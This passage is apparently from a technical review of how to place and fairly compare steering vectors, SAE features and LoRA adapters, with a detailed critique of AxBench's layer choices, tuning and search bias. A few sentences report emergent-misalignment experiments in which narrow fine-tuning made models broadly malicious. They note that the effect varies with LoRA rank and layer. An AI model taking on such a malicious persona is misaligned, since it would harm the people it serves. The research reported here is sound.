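Most LoRA training adapts many layers together, so no single layer has to produce the whole effect. If 20 layers each add a vector 2.5% as long as the residual stream, all in the same direction, the additions sum to about half its length. Adapters in later layers can also learn to work with the changes made by earlier ones. It therefore makes more sense to ask which layers can be left out than which single layer is best.

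There is also a difference in reach between adapting one weight matrix and editing the stream. Suppose an edit has the form Φ(h) = (I + M)h + c, and W is a matrix that reads the edited stream. Then

WΦ(h) = (W + WM)h + Wc

Ferrao and colleagues use this to show that, for activations close to a given one, their adapter acts on W like a LoRA update with an added constant. The update's rank is at most the number of features being adjusted. Their proof assumes a network without residual connections. In a real transformer, the edited stream also continues past W to every later block, so matching the edit with weight updates would require adapting the matrices in all those blocks. A stream edit at layer 15 and a LoRA update at layer 15 are therefore different interventions even when they have the same rank.

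One way to test which layers of a multi-layer adapter matter is to train it on every layer and then remove parts. In a 48-layer model, removing the adapters from the first and last 12 layers lowered misalignment by only about 25%, so the middle half was enough for most of the effect. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports a different pattern for an adapter trained to reason. Removing the adapter from layer 44, 45, 46 or 62 changed the model's next-token probabilities the most. That measure doesn't show whether the answers got worse, and late layers may affect it more because there are fewer blocks between them and the output.

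Removing parts of a finished adapter shows which parts it depends on, but testing what a smaller set of layers could have learned requires training an adapter on only those layers from the start. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) trained adapters on different ranges of layers to answer medical questions, with a separate learning rate for each range. Layers 1 to 34 gave the best multiple-choice results overall. Adapters restricted to the upper layers did poorly, sometimes worse than the model before adapter training. Adapting every layer gave near-random answers and repetitive text. Since that includes layers 1 to 34, the result looks more like failed training than evidence that the location was unsuitable.

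### Choosing weight matrices, rank and learning rate

LoRA replaces the choice of site with a choice of weight matrices. In a gated MLP, the output for an input x is

W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Updating the gate or up matrix changes how strongly the hidden units respond to x. Updating the down matrix changes what those units add to the stream, and at rank r the change lies in only r directions.

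*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared LoRA placements when training models to be safer without losing reasoning ability. Adapting only the MLPs worked about as well as adapting both MLPs and attention. Among the MLP matrices, the up matrix alone gave the best trade-off, and the down matrix alone was clearly worse. The rank-1 reasoning adapter also depended mainly on its MLP parts, and removing gate updates had the largest average effect. The model still beat the original on the three reasoning tests without the adapter's attention parts, but without the MLP parts it did badly on all three and worse than the original on one.

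The MLPs are therefore a sensible first choice for adapters, though neither study tried to induce a concept. They may work better because adapters on the gate and up matrices can respond to context before anything enters the residual stream. A concept that should appear in every reply may need less of this response to context, so the down matrix or the attention output could work just as well. Adila and colleagues place their adapters after the whole block, which avoids the choice of matrix.

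An adapter's rank can change the behaviour it learns. In *emergent misalignment on a budget*, rank 32 generally caused more misalignment than rank 4. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found the opposite in Qwen2.5, where broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the rank rose from 1 to 64, while insecure code became more common. One proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill, so training uses an existing direction for malicious behaviour instead. The experiments differ in more than rank, so they don't show which trend is typical. A comparison of layers should at least keep the rank fixed, then retest the best few layers at another rank.

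An adapter's learning rate has a role similar to a steering coefficient, since it affects how far the weights move, so it needs a separate search for each set of layers. If the layers have the same dimensions, adapting twenty of them trains twenty times as many parameters as adapting one at the same rank. Raising the rank at the single layer would equalise the count but also change the kind of update the adapter can learn. Reporting both comparisons is better than treating either as the fair one.

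LoRA has the least evidence of the three families. The experiments above concern misalignment, reasoning, safety and medical knowledge, and none trains an adapter to keep mentioning a chosen subject. None compares steering vectors, SAE features and LoRA across the same layers for the same ordinary concept. The starting locations below are therefore first guesses.

| Family | Main constraint | Usual starting location | What to sweep |
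|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | The concept must be present in the activations and still affect later layers | Residual stream, 40 to 60% of the way up | Layers and coefficients together |
| Trained steering vector | Each layer and token set needs its own training run | Residual stream at a middle layer | Two or three layers, with training settings or a coefficient for each |
| SAE feature | Only some layers have a dictionary, and many features have little effect on output | The dictionary nearest the middle, using a feature with a measured effect | Features within each layer, then layers, with a coefficient for each feature |
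| Trained SAE-feature adapter | As above, and the result can depend heavily on the dictionary | A middle layer with a suitable dictionary | Layers, dictionaries and sparsity, with a separate test of ability |
| LoRA at one layer | One weight update must produce the whole effect | MLP matrices, 40 to 60% of the way up | Layers and learning rates at a fixed rank, then rank |
| LoRA over many layers | It acts on all tokens by default, and its layers learn together | MLP matrices in the middle half of the model, compared with all layers | Ranges of layers and learning rates, then matrices and rank |

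## Comparing methods when each works best at a different location

If a benchmark tests every method at the same layer, its ranking depends partly on which methods work well at that layer. AxBench is worth examining in detail because it covers steering vectors, SAE features and low-rank adapters, and later papers reuse its scores.

### Where each method acted in AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested single-layer methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They applied the adapters to four layers at once. The table lists the settings for the 9B model.

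| Method | Site | Layers | Tokens | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Residual stream | 20 or 31 | All | Best of 14 coefficients for each concept |
| SAE feature | Residual stream | 20 or 31 | All | Best of 14 coefficients for each concept |
| ReFT-r1 | Residual stream | 20 or 31 | All | Best of 14 coefficients for each concept |
| LoRA | Attention output matrix | 12, 20, 31 and 39 together | All | As trained |
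| LoReFT | Residual stream | 12, 20, 31 and 39 together | Some prompt tokens | As trained |

ReFT-r1 is a single direction trained both to detect a concept and to produce it. In the 2B model, the adapters acted at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. AxBench's list of settings doesn't specify which tokens LoReFT edited. A follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), kept the same four layers and edited the first five and last five prompt tokens.

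AxBench varied the batch size, learning rate and number of passes over the data when tuning LoRA and LoReFT, but tried only one set of layers for each. LoRA also changed only the attention output matrix, although the safety and reasoning experiments described earlier favoured the MLP matrices. AxBench therefore measures LoRA at only one placement, which may not be a good one.

The single-layer methods had an advantage because Wu and colleagues tuned their strength. For each concept, they generated replies to ten instructions at 14 coefficients, chose the best coefficient on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. They scored LoRA and LoReFT only at their trained strength. The follow-up applied a coefficient to adapter updates as well.

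The trained single-layer methods had a disadvantage in tuning. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings on ten concepts by how well each method detected a concept, and not by how well it steered. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it. Their own results show how poor a guide this is:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (overall score) |
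|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods detect concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing SAE features by detection greatly improved detection and made steering slightly worse, so the best settings for detection could be far from the best settings for steering. LoRA and LoReFT can't detect concepts, so they avoided the disadvantage of having their settings chosen by detection. Difference in means has no training settings to tune.

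SAE features were at a further disadvantage in the 2B model. No SAEs existed for the instruction-tuned version at the time, so Wu and colleagues steered that version with features from the base model. For the 9B model, they used features from the instruction-tuned version.

### How the layer changes the ranking

The 9B results show how much the choice of layer can matter.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Change |
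|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 | −0.003 |
| LoReFT, four layers | 0.777 | 0.764 | −0.013 |
| LoRA, four layers | 0.602 | 0.580 | −0.022 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | −0.229 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 | −0.164 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 | −0.051 |

At layer 20, difference in means leads SAE features by 0.131. At layer 31, the lead shrinks to 0.018, and difference in means wins on 52.2% of concepts, with ties counted as half. With 500 concepts, the standard error of that percentage is up to 2.2 points, so the two methods are about level at layer 31. ReFT-r1 leads LoRA by 0.028 at layer 20 but trails it by 0.179 at layer 31.

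The columns differ in concepts as well as layer, because each has its own 500 concepts, taken from the feature labels of that layer's dictionary. If the layer 31 concepts were harder to express, every method would score lower there. Prompting doesn't depend on a layer, and its score hardly changes between the columns, which suggests that the two sets are about equally difficult.

LoRA and LoReFT are a second and perhaps better control. They act at the same four layers in both columns, so only the concepts change, and their scores fall by at most 0.022. The much larger falls for ReFT-r1 and difference in means therefore probably come from the change of layer. The controls can't rule out that the layer 31 concepts are harder for single vectors in particular. Steering at layer 20 towards the layer 31 concepts would show whether they are.

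AxBench's main ranking averages four scores for each method, two from middle layers and two from layers about three quarters of the way up the model. LoRA averages 0.615 and ReFT-r1 0.543. At the two middle layers alone, LoRA averages 0.62 and ReFT-r1 0.63. Someone choosing between them would presumably use ReFT-r1 at a middle layer, and the AxBench scores there are no reason to prefer LoRA.

The effect of the coefficient also depends on the layer. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose with the coefficient and then fell, while in the later layers it rose over roughly the whole range.

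### Gains from training at the same layer

In AxBench, an ordinary trained steering vector scored 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model, the worst of all the steering methods. Wu and colleagues later trained a vector of almost the same form at the same layer and on all tokens, also to make the example replies more probable, and it scored 0.788. The location was the same, so the whole gain came from other choices.

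One of these choices was to multiply the vector by a random coefficient at each training step, so that it would work at many strengths. The original vector was trained only at a coefficient of 1. Wu and colleagues also chose the settings by steering score, which led to a learning rate eight times higher and four times as many passes over the data. AxBench's scores at this layer, 0.322 for difference in means and 0.024 for the trained vector, were therefore a badly misleading comparison of the two methods.

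The follow-up's main contribution is a new objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS). It trains on pairs of replies to the same request, where yᶜ contains the concept and y is an ordinary reply. With the vector switched on, it computes

Δ⁺ = β log p(yᶜ) / |yᶜ| − log p(y) / |y|

where p is the probability under steering and |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. The weight β is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for y exceeds that for yᶜ, with a minimum of 1. If the two log-probabilities are −110 and −150, β is 40. Replies that the model finds very unnatural, such as a programming answer about a bridge, therefore count for more.

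Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺), where σ is the logistic function, so it favours the concept reply over the ordinary one. A second term trains the model to favour the ordinary reply when any positive component along the vector has been removed from the activations. An earlier preference objective, BiPO, also keeps the steered model close to the original one, and scored only 0.217 at layer 20.

The table compares the methods on both sets of concepts for the 9B model, and on 100 concepts for two larger Gemma 3 models.

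| Method | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, ordinary objective | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS adds 0.104 with the vector at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.044 with it at layer 31. Moving the vector from layer 31 to layer 20 without changing the objective adds 0.268. The choice of layer therefore makes more difference here than RePS does, although the concepts also differ between the columns.

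Which method scores higher also depends on the vector's layer. The vector beats LoReFT by 0.135 at layer 20 and loses by 0.135 at layer 31. LoReFT's score barely changes because it uses the same four layers in both comparisons. The pattern is similar in Gemma 2 2B, where the vector roughly matches LoReFT at layer 10 (0.756 versus 0.758) but trails it by about 0.2 at layer 20 (0.606 versus 0.805).

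The effect also appears when suppressing a concept. Wu and colleagues used negative coefficients to suppress concepts that the prompt asked for. In the 9B model, the RePS vector's suppression score was 1.100 at layer 20 and 0.834 at layer 31, while a prompt forbidding the concept scored 1.447 and 1.431, respectively.

The vector's large lead in the Gemma 3 models is harder to interpret. Every method had the same nominal budget of 168 runs, but only the vector's search included the choice of layer. It covered seven candidate layers, from 14 to 38 in the 12B model, while LoRA and LoReFT each had one fixed set of four layers. Wu and colleagues found large differences between layers in these models, so the search probably helped the vector considerably. They also ruled out a full search for LoReFT in the 27B model because it would have taken too many runs, so LoReFT's score of 0.436 is weak evidence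 against it. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve both adapters.

Their development set, which had only three concepts, could also have favoured the vector. They trained RePS vectors for ten random concepts and kept the three whose scores best tracked the average as the coefficient changed. Those three may represent the average less well for LoRA.

### Gains from changing the tokens

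Unlike ordinary full-sequence vectors, the prompt-only vectors of Bao and colleagues use only prompt tokens and have a trained coefficient. Including a full-sequence version with a trained coefficient makes it possible to separate the effects of these two differences. All scores below come from one layer per model.

| Model and objective | Full sequence, searched coefficient | Full sequence, trained coefficient | Four prompt tokens, trained coefficient |
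|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.663 | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 0.788 | 0.821 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary | 0.798 | 0.919 | 1.049 |
| Gemma 2 2B, preference | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 9B, preference | 0.892 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, preference | 0.947 | 0.982 | 1.102 |

The effect of location is the difference between the last two columns. It is positive in all six rows, ranging from 0.019 to 0.038 in the Gemma models and reaching 0.120 and 0.130 in Qwen. In Gemma 2 2B with the ordinary objective, most of the total 0.095 gain comes from training the coefficient. In Qwen, training the coefficient and changing the tokens contribute about equally with the ordinary objective, while changing the tokens accounts for most of the gain with the preference objective.

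The comparison of tokens has fewer confounds than the comparison that measures the gain from training the coefficient, because Bao and colleagues ran both of its conditions themselves. For the Gemma models, they took the scores in the first column from the RePS paper, so part of the gain from training the coefficient may come from differences in code or in the judge's behaviour.

A prompt-only vector relies on attention in later layers, so its best layer may be earlier than a full-sequence vector's. Testing both at one middle layer can't show whether it is. In Qwen, the prompt-only vector beat even a prompt asking for the concept, 1.102 to 1.060. A layer search might increase that lead or help the full-sequence vector catch up.

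### Gains from choosing SAE features

The SAE score rose from 0.191 in AxBench to 0.546 in Arad et al. Both scores come from layer 20 of the 9B model, so location explains none of the increase. Part of it came from differences in set-up, and the rest came from selecting features by output score, which left out every concept whose feature failed.

A score that leaves out these concepts measures something different from the other scores in AxBench. For example, if 40% of the concepts passed, counting the others as 0 would lower an average of 0.546 to 0.22. In their results table, Bao and colleagues nevertheless list 0.546 for SAE features next to 0.322 for difference in means. The two figures come from different judges and sets of concepts, so they don't show that SAE features steer better.

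Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a broader case for SAE features. They argue that poor labels caused much of the weak result in AxBench, and they find new labels by using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag posts by topic. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens at which a feature is active, and flag the post if the share exceeds a threshold.
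2. Compare the flagged posts with those that carry a given tag, using an F1 score adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable. The adjustment treats every tag as if it occurred in one post in a thousand, which penalises false alarms heavily.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They applied this to 11 Stack Exchange sites and steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping at layers 17 and 32. For several sites, the average overall score was about the same as AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting still did better.

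The layer probably explains little of the improvement. Layer 32 is next to AxBench's layer 31, where SAE features had scored only 0.140. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features, using each feature's published label, and got results close to AxBench's, which suggests that clamping and the new coefficient search weren't responsible either. They developed the method at layer 32 without tuning it on layer 17, so tuning is unlikely to explain the good results there.

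Jørgensen and Hansen selected a separate coefficient for each feature. Wu and colleagues also selected one for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a difference and describe AxBench as using one value for all features. The studies actually differ in the amount of search. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values on 20 instructions, using 15 to select the coefficient and five to test it, and averaged over repeated splits.

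The remaining differences are the features and the concepts. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their published labels, so the choice of feature matters apart from the label's wording. However, prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than a label such as "layout attributes in a UI design context".

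The comparison is unfair to LoRA because its score comes from AxBench's harder concepts. LoRA, too, would probably do better on baseball. The procedure also picks concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature, while LoRA has to learn whatever concepts the benchmark contains. Jørgensen and Hansen show that well-chosen features steer far better than AxBench suggested. To show that SAE features match LoRA or beat difference in means, they would need to train those methods on the same tags.

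The judge, GPT-4o mini, adds some uncertainty to all these comparisons. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched a label but received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than the judge on some scores. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method, but it was too small to rule this out.

### Two fair ways to compare

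A matched comparison applies every method at the same site, layer and tokens, so it shows only which edit works best at that location. It suits research on how a direction is made, such as whether training finds a better vector than subtracting averages. However, the shared location may suit one method better, as layer 31 seems to suit LoReFT better than a single vector. Repeating the comparison at three or more layers, with the same concepts at each, shows whether the ranking depends on the layer.

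Some pairs of methods can't be matched exactly by location. A difference-in-means vector, an SAE feature and a LoReFT edit can all act on the residual stream at layer 20 and on the same tokens, if an SAE has been trained on that layer. LoRA changes weights, so its closest match is an update to a matrix that writes to the residual stream in the same layer.

A best-location comparison tests each method at the location where it works best. It helps practitioners choose a method, but the search for locations must be equally large for every method. AxBench uses the same layer for its vectors and SAE features but four layers for its adapters, and it does not search over locations for any of them, so it is neither a same-location nor a best-location comparison.

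It is hard to decide what counts as treating the methods equally. One option is to give each method the same number of trials, where a trial is one complete configuration scored on the development set. The table shows one way to allocate 100 trials for each method.

| Method | Locations | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 10 layers | 10 coefficients |
| Trained vector | 5 layers × 2 token sets | 10 combinations of learning rate and coefficient |
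| SAE feature | 5 layers with dictionaries | 4 features × 5 coefficients |
| LoReFT | 5 sets of layers × 4 token sets | 5 learning rates |
| LoRA | 5 ranges of layers × 4 choices of matrices | 5 learning rates |

Methods given the same number of trials can use different amounts of compute. Difference in means needs ten vectors for its 100 trials, while LoRA needs 100 training runs. A researcher with a fixed number of GPU hours may care more about the best result per hour, which favours methods that need less compute. Reporting the score and compute used after 10, 30 and 100 trials lets readers compare methods by either trials or compute.

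A layer chosen once on development concepts can be reused for all later concepts, whereas a coefficient or SAE feature chosen for each concept requires a new search every time. AxBench, for example, tests 14 coefficients for each concept. A practical comparison should count one-time and per-concept search separately, because their importance depends on how many concepts someone needs.

Comparing methods at their best layers can give a different ranking from comparing them at the same layer, and both rankings can be correct. If ReFT-r1 beats LoRA when each uses its best layers but loses when both use layer 31, ReFT-r1 is the better choice for anyone who can choose the layer, while LoRA is less sensitive to a bad choice. The case for a method is much stronger if it wins both comparisons.

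### How searching inflates a score

A larger search gives a method more chances to find a good location, and also more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose someone tests 22 layers that are all equally good, with a true score of 0.60. Each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of n such scores exceeds the true score by an average of

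bias = e_n × 0.05

where e_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 22 layers, e_n is 1.91, so the best layer appears to score about 0.70, which is 0.10 too high.

| Configurations tested | e_n | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| 22 | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| 110 (22 layers × 5 coefficients) | 2.54 | 0.13 |

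Comparing a vector's best score across 22 layers with LoRA's score at one fixed location will make the vector appear about 0.10 better, even when the methods are equal. That difference is as large as the gain from RePS at layer 20. Noise large enough to cause this difference is realistic for small tests. In the RePS experiments, the best scores of three identical runs differed by up to 0.05.

The calculation gives an upper estimate of the bias in many real sweeps. If every layer is tested on the same prompts, an easy set raises all the scores and doesn't affect which layer scores highest. Interventions at neighbouring layers also tend to produce similar errors, so 22 layers give fewer than 22 independent chances of a high score by luck. And if one layer is much better than the rest, it usually scores highest despite the noise, so the bias is small.

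Searching equally for every method doesn't fully solve the problem, because a method with erratic scores gains more from the same search than a stable one. With noise of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the bias for 22 layers doubles to 0.19. Testing the chosen configuration on new data removes this bias. In the example, the winning layer would then score 0.60 on average, regardless of how many layers were searched.

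AxBench applies this remedy to its coefficients. If the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of five replies has a standard error of 0.36. The best of 14 equally good coefficients would then score about 0.6 too high on the five instructions used to select it. Scoring it on the other five instructions removes that bias.

New data can't fix a poorly chosen coefficient, however, and with so much noise the selected coefficient will often be some way from the best one. Methods with a narrow usable range suffer most, because a small error can leave the concept out or ruin the text. Settings chosen on few concepts have the same problem. Bao and colleagues tuned on three concepts, as did the RePS researchers. With a standard deviation of 0.37 between concepts, a mean over three has a standard error of 0.21, and using the same three for every setting removes only part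 of that noise.

The test data should be new in whatever way the result is meant to generalize. New prompts are enough to test a claim about one concept, but testing a claim that a layer is good for concepts in general also requires new concepts.

### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison between methods only if the paper gives these details:

- **Location.** The site, the layers, the numbering convention and the exact tokens for every method, including whether chat-formatting tokens count as part of the prompt.
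- **Search.** Every location and setting tried for each method, the number of trials and the compute. A fixed location needs a reason.
- **Selection measure.** The score used to choose the settings. For a steering comparison, this should be a steering score for every method.
- **Strength.** The grid of coefficients, whether the best value lay at its edge, and the size of the change relative to the residual stream. Adapters need a strength search if vectors get one.
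- **Separate test data.** The prompts and concepts used for selection, and the different ones used for the final scores.
- **All locations.** The score at each layer tested, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.
- **The same concepts.** One set of concepts for every method and layer. If a method can't handle some of them, the report should give the share it covers and an average that counts the failures.
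- **Rerun baselines.** New runs of the competing methods with the same judge, reply length and order of averaging. Reply length is easy to overlook. The RePS experiments allowed 128 tokens for Gemma 2 and 768 for Gemma 3, so the scores for the two families aren't directly comparable. Any score copied from another paper needs a label.
- **Reference points.** The unmodified model, a prompt asking for the concept, and a random vector of the same length at the same location.
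- **Uncertainty.** The standard error of the difference between methods, computed concept by concept, and the spread over repeated training runs.
- **Subscores.** The concept, instruction and fluency scores at the chosen coefficient, since two methods can reach the same overall score with very different replies.
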